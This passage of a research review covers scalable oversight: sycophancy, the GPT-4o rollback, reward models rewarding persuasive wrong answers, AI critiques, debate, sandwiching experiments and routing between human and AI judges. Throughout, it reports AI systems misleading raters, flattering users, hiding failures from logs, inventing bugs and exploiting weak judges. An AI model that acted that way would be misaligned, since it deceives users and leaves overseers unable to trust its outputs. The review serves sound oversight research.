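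The original researchers replied that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts and that common training software cuts them short. They said they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time cannot check a long article either. They still consider the misleading behaviour unintended, but accept that others may disagree about what counts as unintended.

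The second point is only partly convincing. People in the study could read the passage for three minutes, but the reward model never saw it, and the paper did not mention this difference. The reading results are therefore good evidence of what can happen when a reward model without access to the facts rewards persuasive arguments, but weak evidence about more careful training. The programming results depend less on the missing text, because the reward there came from running the programs.

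### Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

A model can also please people by agreeing with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes AI sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through flattery or agreement that does not improve the answer. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues in which a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. But in that study's tests with people, the researchers had explicitly told the model to deceive the people, so the tests are weaker evidence that ordinary training produces models that mislead anyone.

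The clearest case in a released product began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April.

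OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to change its training and standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy.

The mechanism is the same here, but the raters are users. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may press thumbs-up on an encouraging answer long before they learn whether quitting was a good idea. The user is also the person being flattered, while a paid rater reading the same conversation might notice the flattery. The case is therefore evidence that approval can mislead training, but it doesn't show how often this happens with paid raters. OpenAI's explanation is also its own diagnosis, not an experimental result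 that others could check.

### Checks before and after training

A developer can set aside questions with known answers, keep them out of training, and test each new version of the model on them. If the reward or approval rate rises but accuracy on these questions does not, the model may be learning to please its raters. The questions should resemble the hard outputs that raters will face, because a model can stay accurate on easy questions while learning to bluff on hard ones.

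A developer can test for sycophancy with paired prompts. For example, it might ask the model to judge the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the model gives the plan 8 out of 10 when it is the user's and 5 when it is a stranger's, the model is responding to what the user hopes to hear. This test works even when nobody knows what score the plan deserves.

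Experts can re-rate a random sample of outputs more slowly, as when measuring rater error, but here the sample should mix outputs from the old and new versions of the model without revealing which is which. The experts should also see the full logs of the model's work. In the worked example, the approval rate was two points too low before training and five points too high afterwards, a change which warns that the model may have learned to please its raters.

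Persuasive answers can mislead experts too. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who look through a few examples may be as easy to mislead as any other rater. Having the expert follow a citation or run a program is safer than asking whether the answer looks right.

To compare false approval rates, the same raters should judge wrong answers from both the old and new models. Testing raters only on the old model's errors is not enough, because the new model's errors may be harder to spot. Wen and colleagues calculated the rates only on questions that both models got wrong. Otherwise, if the new model had learned to answer the easy questions, its remaining errors would be on harder ones, and its false approval rate could rise even if it had not become more persuasive.

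This check can also take fewer expert judgements than measuring accuracy. By a standard calculation, experts would have to check about 1,100 outputs from each version of the model to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% four times out of five. Detecting a rise in the false approval rate from 30% to 50% takes about 93 wrong outputs from each version. To find those, experts would have to check about 470 outputs from the old version and 370 from the new one.

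**Stopping early.** A developer can save copies of the model throughout training, test each on reference items and release the most accurate one rather than the one with the highest reward. The chosen copy then needs testing on a second set of items, because the highest of many scores will partly be luck. Stopping early helps when quality rises before it falls, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If raters reward the wrong thing from the start, the best copy may be the one from before training.

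### Modelling what raters believe

Developers could also keep the ratings but interpret them differently. In the CUDA example, a developer who knew that raters put the chance of a hidden failure at 10% could work backwards from the low rating they give an empty log. A rating of −0.8 would mean that they value a hidden failure at −8, and the developer could then train the agent to avoid hidden failures.

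Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases where they knew exactly what the rater believed. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best behaviour in all four, and the corrected method found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings in that case were consistent with more than one set of values.

Collecting more ratings does not always reveal what people want. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden errors, so raters give both kinds of success the same rating. The developer cannot work out two separate values from that one rating, so the ratings are consistent with raters either disliking or liking hidden errors. Lang and colleagues give an example in which a reward that fits the ratings perfectly leads to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF.

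When the ratings are enough to determine what raters value, a small error about raters' beliefs provably causes only a small error about their values. But a developer would still need to learn what real people believe. Beliefs differ between raters, and nobody forms an opinion about every file and setting on a computer. In *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) suggest using an AI model's internal representations to imitate raters' beliefs, and show how a developer might proceed without knowing those beliefs exactly. They call the proposal preliminary.

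Raters also have beliefs about what an AI is capable of. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who assumes the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car drives imperfectly, following that preference could send it off the cliff. A rater who underestimates the car will make it take the longer road unnecessarily.

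In a study with people, the researchers found that beliefs about an AI's abilities change which behaviour people prefer, and that simple prompts can shift those beliefs. They also prove, for a simplified setting, a limit on how much performance can drop when those beliefs are wrong. Their theory uses an ideal belief only as a point of comparison, and they do not suggest that developers calculate it. A developer can still tell raters how often the car makes mistakes before asking them to choose a road.

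That would not help with the CUDA log, where raters don't know what has already happened. Lang and colleagues mention two alternatives for such cases. A developer could combine many cheap ratings of the log with a few expensive ones from people who inspect the whole computer, or raters could question the AI about what it did. Questioning depends on the AI answering truthfully, and they describe getting it to do so as an unsolved problem.

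## Helping raters with AI critiques and debate

Checks like these can reveal that raters are approving wrong outputs, but they do not make the raters better judges. To improve raters' judgment, a developer can try rater assistance, which means showing them AI-made critiques, arguments or evidence before they decide. The assisting model is often the same one that wrote the output, or a closely related one, so it may repeat the same mistakes.

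### Forms of help and what they assume

The simplest form of AI help is free conversation, in which the rater asks the model anything about the question and then decides. The rater can also clear the conversation and ask again in different words to see whether the answer changes. This helps only if the model contradicts itself or sounds unsure more often when it is wrong.

A model can help a rater by writing a critique that lists the flaws in an output, which the rater then checks. This depends on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user wants a program that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code accepted any path starting with those characters, and the critique pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass too. A rater who hadn't thought of this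 could confirm it in a minute by trying "/safedir2".

A model can also write the strongest case for each of two answers. Only one answer is right, so at least one of the arguments must contain a mistake, and the rater has to work out which.

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, the arguments respond to each other:

1. Two copies of a model receive opposite answers to defend.
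2. Each writes an argument.
3. Each reads the other's argument and replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A judge who knows less than the debaters picks the answer they believe.

Debate relies on the assumption that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, because lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The assumption could fail if a false argument has so many steps that the honest debater cannot find the faulty step.

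Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure, since the user must decide whether to accept a single model's answer.

### Sandwiching

If nobody can check an output, nobody can tell whether help made raters better at judging it. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this called sandwiching, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, developed into an experimental design:

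1. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than most people but less capable than experts.
2. Non-experts use the model to do the task, without help from experts or anything experts have written.
3. Once the non-experts are satisfied, experts score the result.

For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model without consulting a doctor or a textbook. Doctors would then grade the advice. The non-experts can't fully check the model's advice, just as no one could fully check a model more capable than any expert, but here the doctors can count the non-experts' mistakes.

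Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version at the AI company Anthropic. Participants could only talk to the model, which had 52 billion parameters, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, which covers many school and professional subjects. The other answered questions about stories from QuALITY. The stories were around 5,000 words long, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read a story in full.

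| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People talking to the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model beat both people alone and the model alone by about ten points or more. But the human results come from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group for scoring far higher than the others without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). This was reasonable because sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model, but it also removed the people least likely to benefit from help.

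Help raised participants' confidence as well as their accuracy. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, taking them from slightly underconfident to overconfident. When the researchers combined the four participants' answers, the group was 99% confident on 84 questions but right on only 81% of them.

### Why accepting every answer is the baseline to beat

Participants described careful ways of questioning the model, such as asking about each answer choice separately and clearing the conversation in between. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and doubt that these methods explain the gain on the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same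 pattern.

This suggests that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the others. A participant who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four choices on the rest would score about 57% alone, as the real participants did. If they accepted the model's answers instead of guessing, and the model was right on 57% of those questions, they would score about 76%, close to the measured 75.4%.

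The close match is partly luck, since the model was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard. Long conversations may also have been a sign of hard questions rather than harmful in themselves. Still, participants could have achieved the whole gain without detecting any mistakes in the model's reasoning. This kind of gain disappears as models learn everything their raters know.

The story questions are better evidence that people can check a model. Participants could not have known the stories in advance, and conversation length had no clear relation to accuracy on these questions. Many participants asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the story for that quotation. This takes seconds, whereas finding the right passage without a quotation could take most of the five minutes.

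A developer therefore needs to compare assisted raters with deference, which means accepting every answer the model gives. Deference is as accurate as the model and takes none of the rater's time.

### What written critiques add

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) tested critiques on summaries that covered one aspect of a text. In one example, a story about a quiet king ends with the words "Minecraft Steve", but the summary says only that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom. The critique says the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. A rater can confirm the setting from the story's last line.

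Raters with AI critiques found about 50% more flaws than unassisted raters. They were also 50% more likely to find the intended flaw in summaries that people had written to mislead them. But most of the flaws they reported came directly from the model. They took about as many flaws from the model as unassisted raters found in total, and added only about half that number themselves. They may have had fewer left to find, or they may not have looked as hard.

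Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques, but also wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. The models could sometimes recognise that an answer was flawed without being able to explain the flaw, so their critiques could not point a rater to it. The researchers found no clear sign that this gap between recognising and explaining flaws closed as models grew.

McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to computer code. They trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, in several steps:

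1. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They tried to choose bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts.
2. The contractors rated several critiques of the altered code for whether they caught the bug, missed other serious problems or complained about trivial ones.
3. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

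The planted bugs gave contractors something definite to check. Without them, contractors agreed less often about which critique was better, and training produced worse critics.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each review. The researchers think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they did not know some of the libraries. On bugs ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless".

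However, CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones, and the researchers could adjust this tradeoff but not eliminate it. When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete or add comments, the resulting critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own and caught about as many real ones. They were also more thorough than critiques by contractors working alone.

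All the code in the main tests contained a known bug, so the results do not measure how often critiques make raters reject sound code. Suppose a critic points out a real bug in 80% of faulty programs and invents one in 30% of sound programs, and a rater who relies on it believes 90% of the critic's reports of real bugs and half of its invented ones. The rater rejects 72% of faulty programs and 15% of sound ones. If more than about 83% of the programs are sound, this rater rejects more sound programs than faulty ones.

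A rater may also reject a faulty program because of an invented bug and miss the real one. The verdict counts as correct, but the same reasoning would fail on the next program. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides a collection of flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the invented language Lojban, with experts' notes on what is wrong with each. It includes some arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify the error. Developers can use the experts' notes to test whether critiques lead raters to the actual flaw.

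Experts see similar strengths and weaknesses in AI reviews of longer work. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AI conference AAAI in which AI reviews appeared alongside human ones. Among committee members who answered a survey, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. These opinions do not measure how many of the AI's criticisms were right.

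### Debate against consultancy

Most early tests of debate gave the debaters a text that the judge could not read, so the debaters knew more than the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used this design with non-expert human judges and both human and AI debaters. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argued for the right answer half the time. Judges were more accurate after debates and needed less information to reach a verdict.

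The human debaters argued more skilfully than the AI debaters. Their skill made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, where many errors arose because the consultant hid the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same text can point out what the other side left out. These results support the claim that truth has an advantage in debate, at least when a passage in the text can settle the dispute.

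*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found the same contrast when AI models of different strengths argued. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy further. In consultancy, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and because the consultants were wrong half the time, the judges became less accurate. The researchers ran each debate twice, swapping the debaters' answers, so that judges favouring whichever debater came first would not distort the results.

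*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker AI models in place of human judges, which let the researchers test many more tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers chose the consultant's side at random. But when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone.

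*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues that may explain the difference. In that study, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Giving the debaters a text that the judge can't see guarantees that advantage. A stronger model may have it too, but the developer would have to check.

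*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments by Engels and colleagues on four contests between an overseer and a stronger system. For a given gap in skill, the overseer was most likely to succeed in debate, but its chances fell in all four contests as the other system became stronger.

Developers can also use a judge's verdicts to train the debaters. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which this made models less likely to exploit flaws in the reward than ordinary training on AI feedback did. In another, training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge, so debate does not remove the risk of over-optimisation.

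### Why a 50% error rate flatters the help

In these comparisons, the researchers assigned the consultant a wrong answer half of the time, which let them measure judges equally well on right and wrong answers. But it also means that a judge who accepted every answer would be right only half of the time. Accepting every answer from a model in use would usually do better than that.

Suppose a judge in a consultancy accepts 85% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. After a debate, the same judge picks the right answer 70% of the time, whichever answer the model would have given.

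| Method | Accuracy if the model is wrong half the time | Accuracy if it is wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 50% | 90% |
| Consultancy | 60% | 80% |
| Debate | 70% | 70% |

Debate is the best method in the first case and the worst in the second, even though the judge is no less skilled there. Debate may still be worthwhile in the second case if wrong answers are dangerous, because the judge catches 70% of them after a debate but only 35% in a consultancy. However, the judge would also reject 30% of right answers.

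A fairer comparison is "open consultancy", in which the model argues for the answer it would actually give. Kenton and colleagues found that debate was not consistently more accurate overall than open consultancy. Their AI judges did better with debate when the model's own answer was wrong, and worse when it was right. In 2026 Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test in which any form of help beat open consultancy with human judges and a leading model.

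### When raters expect the model to be right

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with people who knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. In the first, 192 people talked to GPT-3.5 and were less accurate than the model alone. Half of them also saw an argument for each answer before the conversation began. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who saw no arguments and 75% for the model. The difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

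The arguments did seem to help when the model was wrong. On those questions, participants who saw both arguments were clearly more accurate, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss when the model was right. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a large effect there could easily be hard to see in the overall score. If the whole four-point difference came from that quarter, the difference on those questions would be about 16 points. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

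The arguments probably worked by making people defer less to the model. Conversation with the model multiplied the odds that participants gave its answer by about five when they had seen no arguments, and by about three when they had. Because the model was usually right, this extra caution made participants' probabilities less accurate overall, although their final choices were no less accurate.

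The second experiment gave people more time and access to the internet. It recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban. GPT-4 was right on 75% of them. For each question, participants followed the same steps:

1. They estimated the probability that each answer was right.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning. Half of them also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word.
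3. They revised their estimates.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

Participants with the research list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%. In the first wave, the list lowered scores slightly (72% against 74%). This difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid a $15 bonus for each right answer, though that wave was smaller. Participants did not beat the model with or without the list. At 20 minutes per question, they spent about 1,700 hours on research and would have done as well by accepting every answer.

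The list was part of the problem. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions listed for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

Research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Several said they concluded the model was right because they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding nothing is weak evidence if the search was unlikely to turn up a contradiction even when the model was wrong. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and 20 minutes of research exposes one in five of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. A search that finds nothing should then raise a rater's confidence only from 75% to about 79%.

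Someone who weighed evidence correctly would sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer, but their average confidence in wrong answers would fall. In the example, their confidence would drop to zero for a fifth of the wrong answers and rise to 79% for the rest, for an average of 63%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that they gave too much weight to anything that agreed with the model. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

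Participants still showed the bias, although all of them had recorded an opinion before seeing the model's answer. A rater who can guess the answer can be biased without seeing it. For instance, someone asked to judge whether a well-regarded model is safe may expect the answer to be yes before the review begins.

Ten other people answered the same questions with internet research but no AI help. They averaged 73%, and two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. With so few people this could be luck, but the model's answer may have held back some of the best researchers.

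Recchia and colleagues tested only simple kinds of help on two-choice questions, using models that are now old, and did not try a debate with several rounds. Results might be better with more expert raters or with tasks that are easier to check.

### Human judges and newer models

Few experiments published in 2026 test human judges with help from recent models. The main exception is the October study by Carro and colleagues, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The debaters' advantage was whatever they knew that the judges did not, since they had no text hidden from the judges.

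The study had 507 participants across five conditions. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges in each condition to start with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Judges chose between two more specific claims before and after reading one debate about them, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

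The gain is less impressive than it looks. Judges in the debate condition started below chance, with 38 right answers out of 92 (41%), so random guessing after the debate would have raised their score to about 50%. They got 53 right (58%), but with so few judges the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the final score could still be due to chance. Other judges, who read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one, scored 58.4%, which was also not significantly above chance.

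Carro and colleagues then combined judges' answers by majority vote, which raised accuracy from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy to 65.3%. These figures reuse answers from people in the other conditions, so they are not independent confirmation. Further discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy.

The study does not include open consultancy, because the consultant argued for an assigned answer, but its results can be roughly compared with simple deference. GPT-5.2, one of the AI judges, picked the right claim 84.8% of the time before reading any debate. A person who accepted its answers would have been far more accurate than the human judges were after reading a debate. Debate could still be useful if nobody knew whether GPT-5.2 was trustworthy, but the human judges were not accurate enough to determine that on their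 own.

AI judges responded to debate less predictably than people did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Results from AI judges, including those of Kenton and colleagues, may therefore not reliably predict how people would do.

The study also casts some doubt on the idea that truth is easier to defend. Panels of seven AI judges read a debate and then discussed it. When all seven were copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often (16.5% of the time) than a wrong one (8.6%). In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer less often (11.1%) than a wrong one (27.8%).

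A developer who wants to give raters critiques or debates can test them on outputs with known answers, using a model that makes mistakes at its natural rate. The test needs to measure the accuracy of the model alone, raters alone, raters who see the model's answer, and raters who also get the critiques or debates. Reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong outputs will show whether the help lets raters spot errors or only makes them more suspicious. If raters spot errors but reject too many right outputs, the developer could show them the evidence without the arguments, or use the help only on the kinds of output where it works.

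## Dividing the judging between people and AI

A developer can also let an AI judge most outputs and give people only those they judge more accurately than the AI does. Routing means deciding, for each output, whether to use the human's judgement or the AI's. Raters then need to be more accurate than the AI only on the outputs they receive.

### How routing by confidence works

The simplest kind of routing relies on the AI's confidence:

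1. The AI judges every output and gives each verdict a confidence score.
2. If the score is above a threshold, the developer uses the AI's verdict.
3. Otherwise, raters judge the output and the developer uses their verdict.

The AI's confidence score can be a number it states, or the share of its repeated attempts that reach the same verdict. If the AI judges a sentence accurate in 40 out of 50 attempts, its confidence is 80%.

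Suppose an AI judges 1,000 outputs and gets 850 right. It has low confidence in 200 of its verdicts, of which 120 are right. If human raters would judge 140 of those 200 outputs correctly, having them judge those outputs instead of the AI raises the total to 870.

This works only under two conditions. First, the AI must generally be more confident when its verdicts are right than when they are wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 200 outputs would be no harder than the rest, and the AI would judge 170 of them correctly. Raters who are right 75% of the time would judge only 150 correctly, so routing would lower the total number of correct verdicts to 830.

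Second, people must do better than the AI on the outputs it is unsure about. If those 200 outputs are hard for people too, and raters judge only 100 correctly, the total also falls to 830.

Even when both conditions hold, raters never see the mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. In the first example, these are 70 of its 150 mistakes.

Researchers often measure the first condition with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies the same rule with a stronger AI in place of the human rater. Its cheap first judge had an AUROC of 0.76 in one test and 0.84 on pairs of answers matched for style. On prose with no reference answer, every AI judge in the study performed close to chance but was still confident, so a confidence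 threshold would catch few of their mistakes.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference answer. The raters were 475 people recruited online, not selected for fact-checking skill, who could research each sentence on the web.

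The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted attempts, which left about 33. They used the most common verdict as the judge's answer and the share of attempts that agreed with it as the confidence score.

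The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Single raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of the five or six raters who judged each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. (The study's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority, which is still below the AI.)

The researchers then used the raters' majority verdict wherever the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, which was the case for 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. On these, raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so this change raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

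Both conditions held. The 280 sentences contained almost half of the AI's mistakes, about 111 of 236, and people judged these sentences more accurately than the AI did. The improvement was still modest, at about 30 more correct verdicts. At the raters' average speed, judging the 280 sentences would take about 61 hours, or two hours for each additional correct verdict.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the result, so the reported gain is probably slightly larger than it would be on new sentences. But routing beat the AI at a range of thresholds, so the gain does not depend on the exact threshold they chose.

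### Why evidence helped more than a verdict

The researchers next tried to make raters more accurate on the sentences they received. They divided new and returning raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's fact-checking report. The table shows how accurate individual raters were on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
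|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much better when the AI was right but much worse when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues call the loss on the AI's errors "over-reliance". Adding a confidence score did not prevent it. Showing only a verdict and a confidence score also made raters less accurate when the AI was wrong. The loss from showing a verdict alone was small enough to be due to chance.

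A rater who sees a verdict can accept it without reading the sources, and an explanation can make a wrong verdict seem justified. A confidence score may add to the impression that someone has already done the checking. Quotations leave raters to reach their own conclusion, and a quotation may be sound even when the AI has misread it. These possible reasons fit the results, but the experiment did not test them separately.

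The report included a warning that it could be misleading, but raters still relied on it too much. A bonus that doubled the pay of raters who were at least 80% accurate did not stop this either. Showing raters two reports with arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate, avoided over-reliance but did not improve accuracy. Raters may have ignored the reports, which together were very long.

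Routing makes over-reliance more harmful because it removes the sentences on which the AI's verdicts are most reliable. The AI judged 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences correctly. If the accuracies in the table applied to the whole set, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts would be right about 81% of the time, compared with 77% for those who saw only evidence. A developer who tested both kinds of help on every sentence would therefore choose the full report, although evidence alone works better on the sentences that raters would receive after routing.

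The researchers then collected more ratings with evidence and took a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences. Routing those sentences to the majority vote gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when they went to the original unassisted raters.

### How practice removed the benefit

Evidence probably does not account for the whole two-point improvement. The researchers had opened this round to everyone who took part in earlier ones, so many raters may have had practice. Single raters in this round were right on 75.1% of the low-confidence sentences, compared with 74.1% for practised raters without any help in a later round.

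The comparison between separate groups gives a better estimate of how much evidence helps. In that comparison, evidence raised single raters' accuracy by six points on 15% of the sentences, or a little under one point overall.

By the later round, single raters without help judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% at the start. Routing was still more accurate than the AI alone, at 90.3% against 87.7%. But evidence no longer made a detectable difference. Showing the full report with its confidence score lowered raters' accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

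Practised raters may have learned to find good sources themselves, in which case the AI's evidence would help them less. Accepting the AI's verdicts would also have lowered their accuracy more than that of the earlier unassisted raters. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, about seven percentage points below the earlier raters and almost 14 below the practised ones.

Motivation may matter too. Among raters who could earn the bonus, those with evidence scored 72.4% on the low-confidence sentences and those without it scored 68.9%, a gap that could be due to chance.

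### What happened on a wider range of tasks

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested routing between people and AI on questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority of three to five raters was right 49.9% of the time. On only 8.9% of all items, people were right and the AI was wrong. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to show whether the 0.4-point gain was real. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was about as good as chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones (AUROC of about 0.5).

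*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which 416 raters made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The raters decided, for example, whether an AI had deceived its user, whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous task, and which of two replies a user had preferred. For each item, the researchers used the most common answer from three raters.

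People without help were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. They often made different mistakes:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A perfect router would pick the right answer whenever either people or the AI had it, reaching 78.0% accuracy (65.3% + 12.7%). People were also more useful partners for the AI than a second AI was. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

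The routing rules captured very little of this potential gain. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, method of adjusting the score, and pairing of people with an AI. For each combination, they used the rule that did best on the test items, which favours routing. The average result was still 0.3 points below that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

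Routing helped in some of the cases that make up the average. Across all the test items, routing between Claude Sonnet and unassisted people reached 68.0% accuracy, one percentage point above the AI alone. On questions about facts that people can look up, it raised accuracy from Claude Sonnet's 81.2% to 86.2%. It did not raise accuracy much on the same questions when the AI was Gemini, which was already right 89.2% of the time.

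The biggest problem was confident mistakes on safety tasks. Across the three datasets about deception, sabotage and dangerous tasks, three routers all missed about 59% of the cases where people could have corrected the AI. On the other five datasets, they all missed only 3% to 4%. For example, Claude Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five on 39 dangerous robot tasks that people judged correctly. A router that accepts consistent answers would never send those tasks to people.

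### When help made people repeat the AI's mistakes

Shi and colleagues also tested two forms of rater assistance. In the first, Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the others for the rater.

The suggested answers hardly changed people's overall accuracy, which went from 62.5% to 61.7%, while the smaller questions raised it to 64.5%. But on items that Claude Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, its suggestions lowered people's accuracy from 36.7% to 20.6%. On items that Gemini got wrong, the smaller questions lowered it from 36.2% to 21.8%. On items the AI got right, the suggestions and the smaller questions raised people's accuracy by 7.3 and 11.5 points, respectively.

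When people saw the suggested answers, they were right and Claude Sonnet wrong on only about 7% of all items, down from 12.7% without them. Even a perfect router, which sends each item to whichever of the two would judge it correctly, would then reach about 72% accuracy.

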